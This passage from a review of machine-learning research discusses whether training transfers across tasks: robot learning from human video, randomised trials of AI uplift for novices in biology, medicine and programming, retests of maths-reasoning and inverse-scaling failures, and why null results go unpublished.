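The researchers ran only 20 to 40 trials per experiment. With 40 trials of each version, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 19 to 59 points on the spice task and about 4 to 46 on the dresser task. With 20, the dresser interval would include zero. But performance improved on all four chores, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

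Kareer and colleagues then repeated the comparison with less capable starting models. One had no robot pretraining. Others were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the scene and task combinations in the company's data for the robots used in the test, and the last was also pretrained on data from many other kinds of robot. Adding human video did not help at 0% or 25%. On the dresser task, it did not help at 50% either and may have made performance worse. The gains were clear from 75% upwards and largest when pretraining included the other robots.

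Egg sorting shows most clearly that pretraining changed what the model could learn from people. Broader pretraining soon stopped improving the robot-only version, which had never seen eggs sorted by colour, but it kept increasing the benefit of the human video. A team with a quarter of the company's data would have found no transfer and might reasonably have abandoned the idea. That null result would have been correct for the team's own model but would have poorly predicted the results of a more broadly trained one. It is harder to say whether variety or quantity made the difference, because the researchers describe both as increasing together.

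They propose that varied pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot actions in the same way. If a hand reaching for an egg produces similar internal activity to a gripper reaching for one, training on the hand also changes what the model does with the gripper. To check, they plotted the model's representations of human and robot recordings in two dimensions. The two kinds of recording formed separate clusters without robot pretraining, and the clusters overlapped more as pretraining became more varied.

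This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Broader pretraining could have caused both the overlap and the better performance without one leading to the other. Maps of this kind also distort distances. A stronger test would change the overlap directly while keeping the pretraining fixed, and measure whether the benefit of human video changed.

In *EgoStudy* (November 2026), Yuan, Guo and colleagues kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours. They trained two kinds of controller: a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which also learns to predict how the video will continue. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model.

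Those are small gains for a hundred times as much human video. With 240 trials per model, each gain has a margin of error of about nine points, so neither is significant by itself. Prediction error on held-out robot recordings is a more sensitive measure and gives better evidence of transfer. The error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the controller and the robot. The errors for wrist rotation and fingertip position showed no consistent improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand tracking is too imprecise to capture these movements, and that human and robot hands grip differently. An overall score would have hidden this null result, and it matters for any task that depends on the fingers.

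They also compared video from a single source with a similar amount from several sources. The single source gave errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as high, but the paper notes that the robot training also differed between the two conditions. That difference probably explains most of the gap. Cutting the mixed human video to 1% raised the error by at most about a quarter, so a lack of variety in the human video is unlikely to have multiplied it several times.

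In EgoStudy, the vision-language-action model represented human and robot recordings more similarly as the amount of human video grew. The world-action model did not, perhaps because it has to distinguish human hands from robots to predict video, yet its success rate rose about as much as the other model's. If those gains are real, a robot can benefit from human video without the growing overlap in representations that Kareer and colleagues observed.

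## Trials that measure whether model ability helps people

The experiments described so far tested models on their own. For many purposes, it matters more whether a person does better with the model than without it. One might expect a model that answers biology questions well to make its user better at biology. Researchers measure this uplift with randomised trials, in which they assign people by chance to work with or without the model and compare the results.

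### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, language models were beating specialists on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners with real laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters.

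The tasks used low-risk materials to simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves. Three of the five tasks made up the core workflow, and the main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

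Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core workflow. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided test for benefit gave a P-value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur about three times in four.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

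| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The largest difference was in growing cells (P = 0.059), a task on which the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). That is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

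### A result that depends on nine people

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core workflow. If two more people in the group with models had completed it, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer participants finished than expected. They calculate that, at the completion rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

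For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biology experts and experienced forecasters to predict what share of beginners in the trial would do the whole job. The median forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. That gain of 15 points is very unlikely, because an interval suited to such small counts puts the real difference between about −10 and +7 points. But a rise from 12% to 27% is also a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the interval for the risk ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models did not enable a large share of beginners to do the whole job, but it can't show whether they doubled a small share.

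Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered beforehand.

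They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so these 21 results are not independent. A second analysis, which used only how far each person got in each task, estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, lists a laboratory pilot whose results also favoured the models, but with five people in each group it was too small to be conclusive.

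The main result therefore shows no significant difference, but it does not show that AI gave no help, and modest help is more likely than none. Developers already cite much smaller trials when they assess the risk of a release. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither of two models offers material help, based on a 20-participant comparison that found no significant difference.

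### Biology questions at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology-related benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one task each, either with or without models. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models.

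The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often as those without. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure as a ratio of accuracies. The error is small here only because the scores are low. If accuracy started at 50%, the same odds ratio would raise it to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

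Scores were low partly because the marking was strict. On three of the benchmarks, participants had to select every correct statement in a list and got no credit for a partly correct selection. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%.

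The exception was a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so a model had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this null result is weak evidence about models in general.

On many of the benchmarks, the models alone scored higher than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found questions from this exam posted online,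 which could explain some of the advantage.

### Why the two biology results differ

Participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models don't explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the two ranges barely overlap. The low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a 2.4-fold rise in accuracy from 5%, and the high end of the laboratory trial's pooled interval is 2.62.

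Hands-on skill is the most obvious difference, since a written answer can't show a beginner how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the models seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes a great deal of manual skill. They did not help people finish assembling DNA, although much of that task is planning that can be done at a computer.

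*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examined the DNA task more closely, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. According to the original records, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right materials and only 12 had completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The 41% may be too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, the models often gave wrong advice about a step that required no manual skill.

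The novices at the computer also started with a complete question written by an expert, which they could pass on to a model, whereas participants in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong and describe it. Two in five of the laboratory participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poor prompts than 2026 models do. Using the models more was not clearly associated with success at growing cells, but the interval was wide (an odds ratio of 1.39, from 0.71 to 2.73).

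People also have to judge the model's answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which makes sense when the model knows more than its user. In the laboratory, the same trust would have led people to the wrong materials, and a beginner might discover the mistake only after days of work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they think a repeat of the trial could show more uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra interprets raw laboratory data better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result comes from beginners using the new models. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the outcome of the 2025 trial and asked them about a repeat. Their median forecast for the group with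 models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A full trial for every release is impractical, so the author proposes running trials about twice a year to help validate the benchmarks that developers can run on each model in between. The author also warns that the results of such a trial depend on both what the models can do and how well the participants use them, so the trial may underestimate what the models can do in practice.

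### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that shows more directly where communication between person and model fails, because its tasks required no manual skill. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden and severe headache, and asked them to imagine having it at home. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge.

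Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time.

None of the three groups with models differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the correct course of action. This null result is much more informative than the one from the laboratory because, with 600 responses per group, the margin of error for a difference is about six points. When GPT-4o worked without a participant, it chose correctly 64.7% of the time, about 20 points more often than the participants did. The trial would almost certainly have detected a gain of that size.

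The models seem to have made people worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13) compared with the groups that had models. The paper's abstract understates this result by describing the groups with models as "no better than the control group".

Part of the models' ability was lost in the conversations themselves, where they mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

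The second loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

All three models date from 2024, and current chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, but higher exam scores would not be enough to show that. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on medical exam questions with how people did when using the models on the same topics, and found almost no correlation. They also replaced the human participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients did better than the humans, and their results only weakly predicted the humans' results.

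Participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more fully. This makes the exact percentages less certain, but the same limitation applies to the control group.

### Experienced programmers

Novices may do badly with a model because they can't tell good advice from bad, while experts can but need time to check it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

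Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had predicted it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Machine learning researchers and economists had predicted savings of 38% and 39%, respectively. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which barely excludes zero, so the result is negative rather than null.

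Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the programmers' deep knowledge of them, and the AI's unreliable suggestions. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The researchers warn that they had too little data to test the explanations properly, and that AI could still save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

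METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that carry out longer pieces of work by themselves. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR's February 2026 update, the estimates were:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
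| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so by the usual standard neither group showed a clear effect. METR thinks AI probably did save time and that the trial missed some of the savings, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore tended to lose the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruitment harder, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

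The switch from a slowdown to an apparent speedup among the returning programmers is larger than chance alone would usually produce. But the second estimate covers only 10 of the original 16 programmers, and the tasks had changed. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which the researchers choose the tasks.

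Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed how misleading people's estimates of AI's help can be. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between programmers' beliefs and the measured results.

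## Which failures held up when tested again

METR's second trial of programmers differed too much from the first to show whether the first was right about the older tools. Retests of failed transfer often have the same problem. What they can show depends on what the researchers kept fixed:

- Repeating the same design on the same model checks whether the original result came from chance or a mistake.
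- Repeating the same design on newer models shows whether the failure still occurs. If a newer model succeeds, the original result may still be correct for the older one.
- Correcting the design shows whether a flaw in the test caused the failure. This works best on the original models, because then only the design has changed.

### School mathematics with the details changed

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, producing 5,000 new problems that required the same steps as the originals. In a second test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, the added clause said that five of them were smaller than average. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted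 the five.

They tested 25 models, including these four:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing names and numbers lowered scores by about 5 points on average across the 25 models, while adding irrelevant clauses lowered them far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

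Both tests measure how robust an ability is, which is related to transfer, by comparing one model's scores on two sets of questions. Neither includes a model without the source training. A smaller experiment in the GSM-Symbolic paper is closer to a test of transfer. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems made harder by one extra clause. The model improved slightly on problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two extra clauses. Later studies of GSM-Symbolic did not repeat this experiment.

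The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores. On problems with new names and numbers, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse than on the originals, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results may come from a copying error. The base and chat versions of Gemma 7B have identical scores on the new problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B show a similar pattern.

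The other 21 results are weak evidence that there was no drop. With 100 original problems, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points, so this analysis would usually miss a five-point drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their critics had asked the wrong question. They argued that someone who understands a problem should still solve it when only the names change, but Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved.

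Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the original models on the original data. Their statistical model allowed some templates to be harder than others, which makes it more sensitive than treating every answer as independent. Eight of the 20 showed a significant difference. They present this as a challenge to the original claim, and it does show that the drop was less general than Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested. But chance would produce only about one significant result in 20 tests, so some of these models do worse on the new problems.

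Part of the difference comes from harder arithmetic. The ICLR Blogposts critique had reported that one template, based on a problem about 62 toys, allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers in the new problems tend to be larger. When they adjusted for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The effect of large numbers also disappeared when the models wrote a short program to do the calculation. A small drop could still remain in those four models, and all 20 models tested are old and have at most 27 billion parameters.

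In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (October 2026), Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues tested newer open models with a corrected design. They corrected ambiguous templates and translated the set into 14 other languages. One problem, for example, had asked how much more likely one roll of the dice was than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference. Across 705 model-language pairs, scores were 3.1 points lower on the new problems than on the originals. The drop was 5.5 points in Russian (95% interval 4.6 to 6.5) and 1.7 points in English (−0.6 to 4.0). Changing the details still seems to make the problems slightly harder, but a drop this small is weak evidence that the models can't reason.

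### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

The larger drop, from adding irrelevant clauses, was statistically significant for all 25 models in the ICLR Blogposts reanalysis. A re-run in March 2026 examined whether the questions were fair. It included the version of GPT-4o available when the original paper came out and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the re-run needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 of the results were usable. On these 945, scores fell by almost the same amount as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable person might take each clause into account, and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. On those 117, adding the clauses lowered the models' scores by no more than two points, and none of the drops was significant.

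This suggests that many of the "mistakes" were sensible readings of badly written questions. If a problem mentions that some of a player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers, subtracting the difference is reasonable.

The size of the effect is less certain. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about four points, so the re-run rules out a 30-point drop but not a 3-point drop. A second audit by a Claude Opus model kept 36% of the questions, and there was again no significant drop on those, but the two audits often disagreed about which questions to keep.

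A more serious limitation is that language models did the auditing. If models share a tendency to be misled, an auditing model may label a clause ambiguous because it would have been misled too. In one rejected clause, an item was on sale for €12 last month, but most people would still use the current price. In the original study, o1-preview made this kind of mistake. It was asked what Liam should pay now and told that prices had been 10% lower last year, and it calculated last year's total. The audit may therefore have removed real failures along with unfair questions. Having people judge the clauses would help separate the two.

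Irrelevant information can also mislead newer models in other settings. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked simple questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, with unrelated statements about probabilities in the middle. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers to questions with five distracting statements were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

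### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, rather than just no better. Entrants sent in 99 tasks with evidence that larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on them, and 11 won prizes. The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just because of a quirk of GPT-3. They had people answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task, and these answers matched the intended ones at least 98% of the time. The re-run of the school maths test had no such check.

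In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model had to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. Asked for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to choose "fonder". In another, the model had to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models chose at random, while larger ones linked beagles with dogs but did not account for the "not", so they chose "dog".

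Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same prompts to Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about four and a half times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline with size. On six, performance fell and then rose again in the largest model, and on one it improved throughout. With a single solved example in the prompt, none of those four tasks showed a steady decline.

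They propose, but did not test, that each task contains an easier, wrong task. Under this explanation, small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the wrong one, and the largest do the right one. They also warn that the tasks were far from solved, since the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest. Each curve has only four model sizes, so the upturn can depend on a single model.

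The contest's organisers later received GPT-4 results for five tasks, and these partly disagree with PaLM's. PaLM's score on Memo Trap began to improve as the models grew, but GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model. On a task about choosing useful new information, PaLM kept getting worse with size, while GPT-4 did well. A reversal in one model family therefore doesn't guarantee a reversal in another.

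These results come from older models, and studies of more recent ones mostly test something else. Gema and colleagues used the Prize tasks but varied how long each model reasoned, not its size. Longer reasoning rarely worsened performance on those tasks, but it did on tasks they had designed to produce this effect, such as the one about fruit.

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) did vary size, but it tested 19 open models that read images and text, and it used ordinary benchmarks instead of the Prize tasks. It compared larger and smaller models from the same family on narrow groups of questions. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions, and 133 of those leads were significant before correction for the number of tests. Chance alone could produce that many, but the strongest cases are harder to attribute to chance. On picture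 puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the 32-billion-parameter version by 22 points. It was right on 44 puzzles that the larger model got wrong, while the reverse happened on 11. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) also reports that larger models did worse on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. These results show that larger models can still be worse at particular things, but not whether they still fail the original 11 tasks.

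### Outcomes so far

The table sorts the main cases by what happened to them later. Some of the later tests were part of the original study. The last column marks later tests designed to answer a different question from the original one.

| Outcome | Case | What later tests found | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held up under the original design | Recalling a fact in the untrained direction | Later models trained to predict the next word still did very poorly | Yes |
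| Held up under the original design | Predicting the joint effect of two genes | Simple baselines often still beat deep models | Yes |
| Held up under the original design | Imitating maths solutions without losing other abilities | Two further models got worse on most other benchmarks | Yes |
| Faded with larger or more varied training | Prize tasks on which larger models did worse | Seven of 11 trends turned upwards or disappeared in PaLM | Yes |
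| Faded with larger or more varied training | Learning chores from human video | Gains appeared after more varied robot pretraining | Yes |
| Produced at least partly by the test | Ignoring irrelevant clauses in maths problems | The drop nearly vanished once a model had removed ambiguous clauses | Yes, with new clauses |
| Produced at least partly by the test | Reasoning about spoken questions | The gap was much smaller within a single model | No, the answers were in text |
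| Produced at least partly by the test | Harm to exam scores from medical training | Most losses vanished when models had to answer with a letter | Yes |
| Open or disputed | Maths problems with new names and numbers | The drop was small and significant in only some models | Yes |
| Open or disputed | Predicting the effect of a gene not seen in training | The ranking of models depended on the metric | Yes |
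| Open or disputed | Effects of RL on maths on other abilities | Two runs with nearly the same model disagreed on some benchmarks | Yes |
| Open or disputed | Learning Newton's law from orbits | A redesigned model represented the force internally | No, it did not have to predict forces in new systems |
| Open or disputed | Combining two invented facts without written steps | Newer models could combine two facts | No, the facts were real |
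| Open or disputed | Image generation improving answers about images | Drawing practice helped when it matched the questions | No, the original tests were broad |
| Positive claim that failed | A frozen language model matches full training | Full training won once researchers tuned the learning rate | Yes |
| Positive claim that failed | Language models improve forecasts of number series | Versions without the language model did as well or better | Yes |
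| Positive claim that failed | Medical training improves exam answers | The advantage vanished when each model had its own best prompt | Yes |

The table leaves out the trials with human participants, because their follow-ups changed the tools, the tasks or the people.

The failures that held up all seem to have occurred because the training never rewarded the missing ability, whether that was recalling a fact in reverse, predicting what is specific to a pair of genes, or giving short answers after training on long solutions. More training of the same kind doesn't solve any of these problems, but different training sometimes does. For example, models learned to recall facts in reverse when they were trained to fill in blanks.

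In the failures that did not hold up, the original training could have produced the ability but had not gone far enough, as with the robots that needed more varied pretraining to learn from human video. This explanation is a hypothesis that fits a handful of cases after the fact. A better test would be to use it to predict, before anyone runs the larger models, which of the open cases will hold up.

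The table also can't show how often failures hold up in general, because researchers don't choose at random what to retest. The March 2026 re-run began out of frustration that people were still applying the 2024 result to current models. Someone with that motive is more likely to pick a result that looks out of date. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models partly because of the expense, so their retest didn't cover the strongest models in the original study. Less famous results, such as the finding that Arabic training gave related languages no special advantage, may not be retested for years, and the lack of a challenge in that time isn't evidence that they hold up.

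## Why failed transfer is seldom published

Nobody keeps a list of abandoned machine learning experiments, so the missing null results are hard to count. The best measurement comes from a field that has little to do with transfer. Engineers solve the equations of fluid flow with numerical methods refined over decades, and many researchers have trained neural networks to give similar answers faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined how often papers in this field report that the network did worse than the numerical methods.

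Of the 400 articles that cited one influential paper, 232 had abstracts that reported how well a method had worked. Of these, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative ones, and none reported only negative ones. An abstract that criticised an older method and then presented a better one counted as positive.

If the networks nearly always won, honest reporting would also show almost entirely wins. McGreivy and Hakim therefore looked separately for unfair comparisons, unfavourable comparisons left out of papers, and papers that were never published.

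### Weak baselines, missing comparisons and missing papers

The review checked for unfair comparisons in 82 articles that compared a network's speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of these, 76 claimed that the network was better, four that it was worse, and two that the results were similar or mixed. A numerical method can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so a fair test must compare the two at equal accuracy or equal running time. It must also use a numerical method that is efficient for the equation in question. Of the 76 articles that claimed the network was better, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules.

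Some of the missing failures were published as successes because the network was compared with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and the numerical method beat the network in seven. In one of the other three, the network's advantage shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. The seven included the influential paper that all 400 articles had cited. It had reported a speed-up of 40 to 80 times, but the network was slightly slower than a better numerical method.

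To test for selective reporting, they used physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn to satisfy the equation directly. Specialists know that PINNs are much slower than standard methods at this job. If authors reported speed whatever the result, papers on PINNs should mention it about as often as papers on faster networks:

| | 76 papers that claim a faster network | 60 papers on PINNs |
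|---|---|---|
| Compare speed in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
| Compare speed anywhere | 76 (100%) | 7 (12%) |

The gap between 80% and 8% exaggerates the bias, because the first group included only papers that compared speed somewhere, while the PINN group had no such requirement. Of the seven PINN papers that compared speed, five (71%) did so in the abstract. The better evidence is that the other 53 of the 60 PINN papers left out a speed comparison that would have been easy to make, since all of them had run a standard method to check the network's accuracy. That figure still needs to be compared with the share of papers with a faster network that also don't mention speed. A close reading found more direct signs of selection, including three papers that used a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract.

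The evidence that papers went unpublished is the weakest of the three. Only four of the 82 articles reported a loss, and some methods that had worked on one equation did worse when other researchers tried them on other problems. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that this suggests papers are missing but doesn't prove it.

These problems may be more or less common in other fields. Choosing a fair baseline for a fluid equation takes expertise in numerical analysis that many machine learning researchers lack. Someone who fine-tunes a language model can compare it with the original, though Jeong and colleagues found with medical models that even this comparison can be unfair. The sampled abstracts also all came from articles that cited one apparent success, which may have raised the share of positive results.

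McGreivy and Hakim call the share of positive results unusually high compared with other scientific fields, although positive results dominate there too. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers across disciplines in which positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005, and a sample of psychology papers in which they reached 96%. These studies counted results differently, so they can't show exactly how much higher this field's share is.

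### Reviewers and authors

Researchers often blame reviewers for the lack of published failures, saying that reviewers want higher benchmark scores. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that reviewers use performance as a stand-in for a paper's worth because novelty and significance are harder to judge. They disclose that some of their own papers had been rejected by reviewers for uncompetitive results.

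Actual reviews offer some support for this. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts classify 500 passages from reviews of language research by the shortcut, if any, the reviewer had taken. The most common shortcut was demanding extra experiments without justification, followed by complaining about a lack of novelty. One reviewer wrote that "transfer learning does not look to bring significant improvements" and added that this was "not surprising". The review guidelines for the field's main conferences warn against this objection, because a result can seem obvious in hindsight even if nobody had established it.

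These passages show that reviewers do dismiss null results, but not how often this leads to rejection. Purkayastha and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out suspicious passages, so the sample is weak evidence about ordinary reviews. Reviewers also make lazy objections to positive results. A direct test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in the outcome.

In the social sciences, most unpublished null results seem never to reach a reviewer. Franco and colleagues (2014) tracked a known set of experiments, so they could count those that were never published. According to Lee, researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports from the same study that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up and 40 points more likely to be published.

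Reviewers may still be partly responsible, because researchers may not bother to write a paper that they expect reviewers to reject. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers' decisions not to write papers and reviewers' rejections are hard to separate as causes. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, adds that null results attract few citations, that writing them up takes time from other work, and that funders favour positive outcomes. McGreivy and Hakim also suspect a more innocent motive, that people who work on machine learning for science are more interested in finding out where it is useful than where it isn't.

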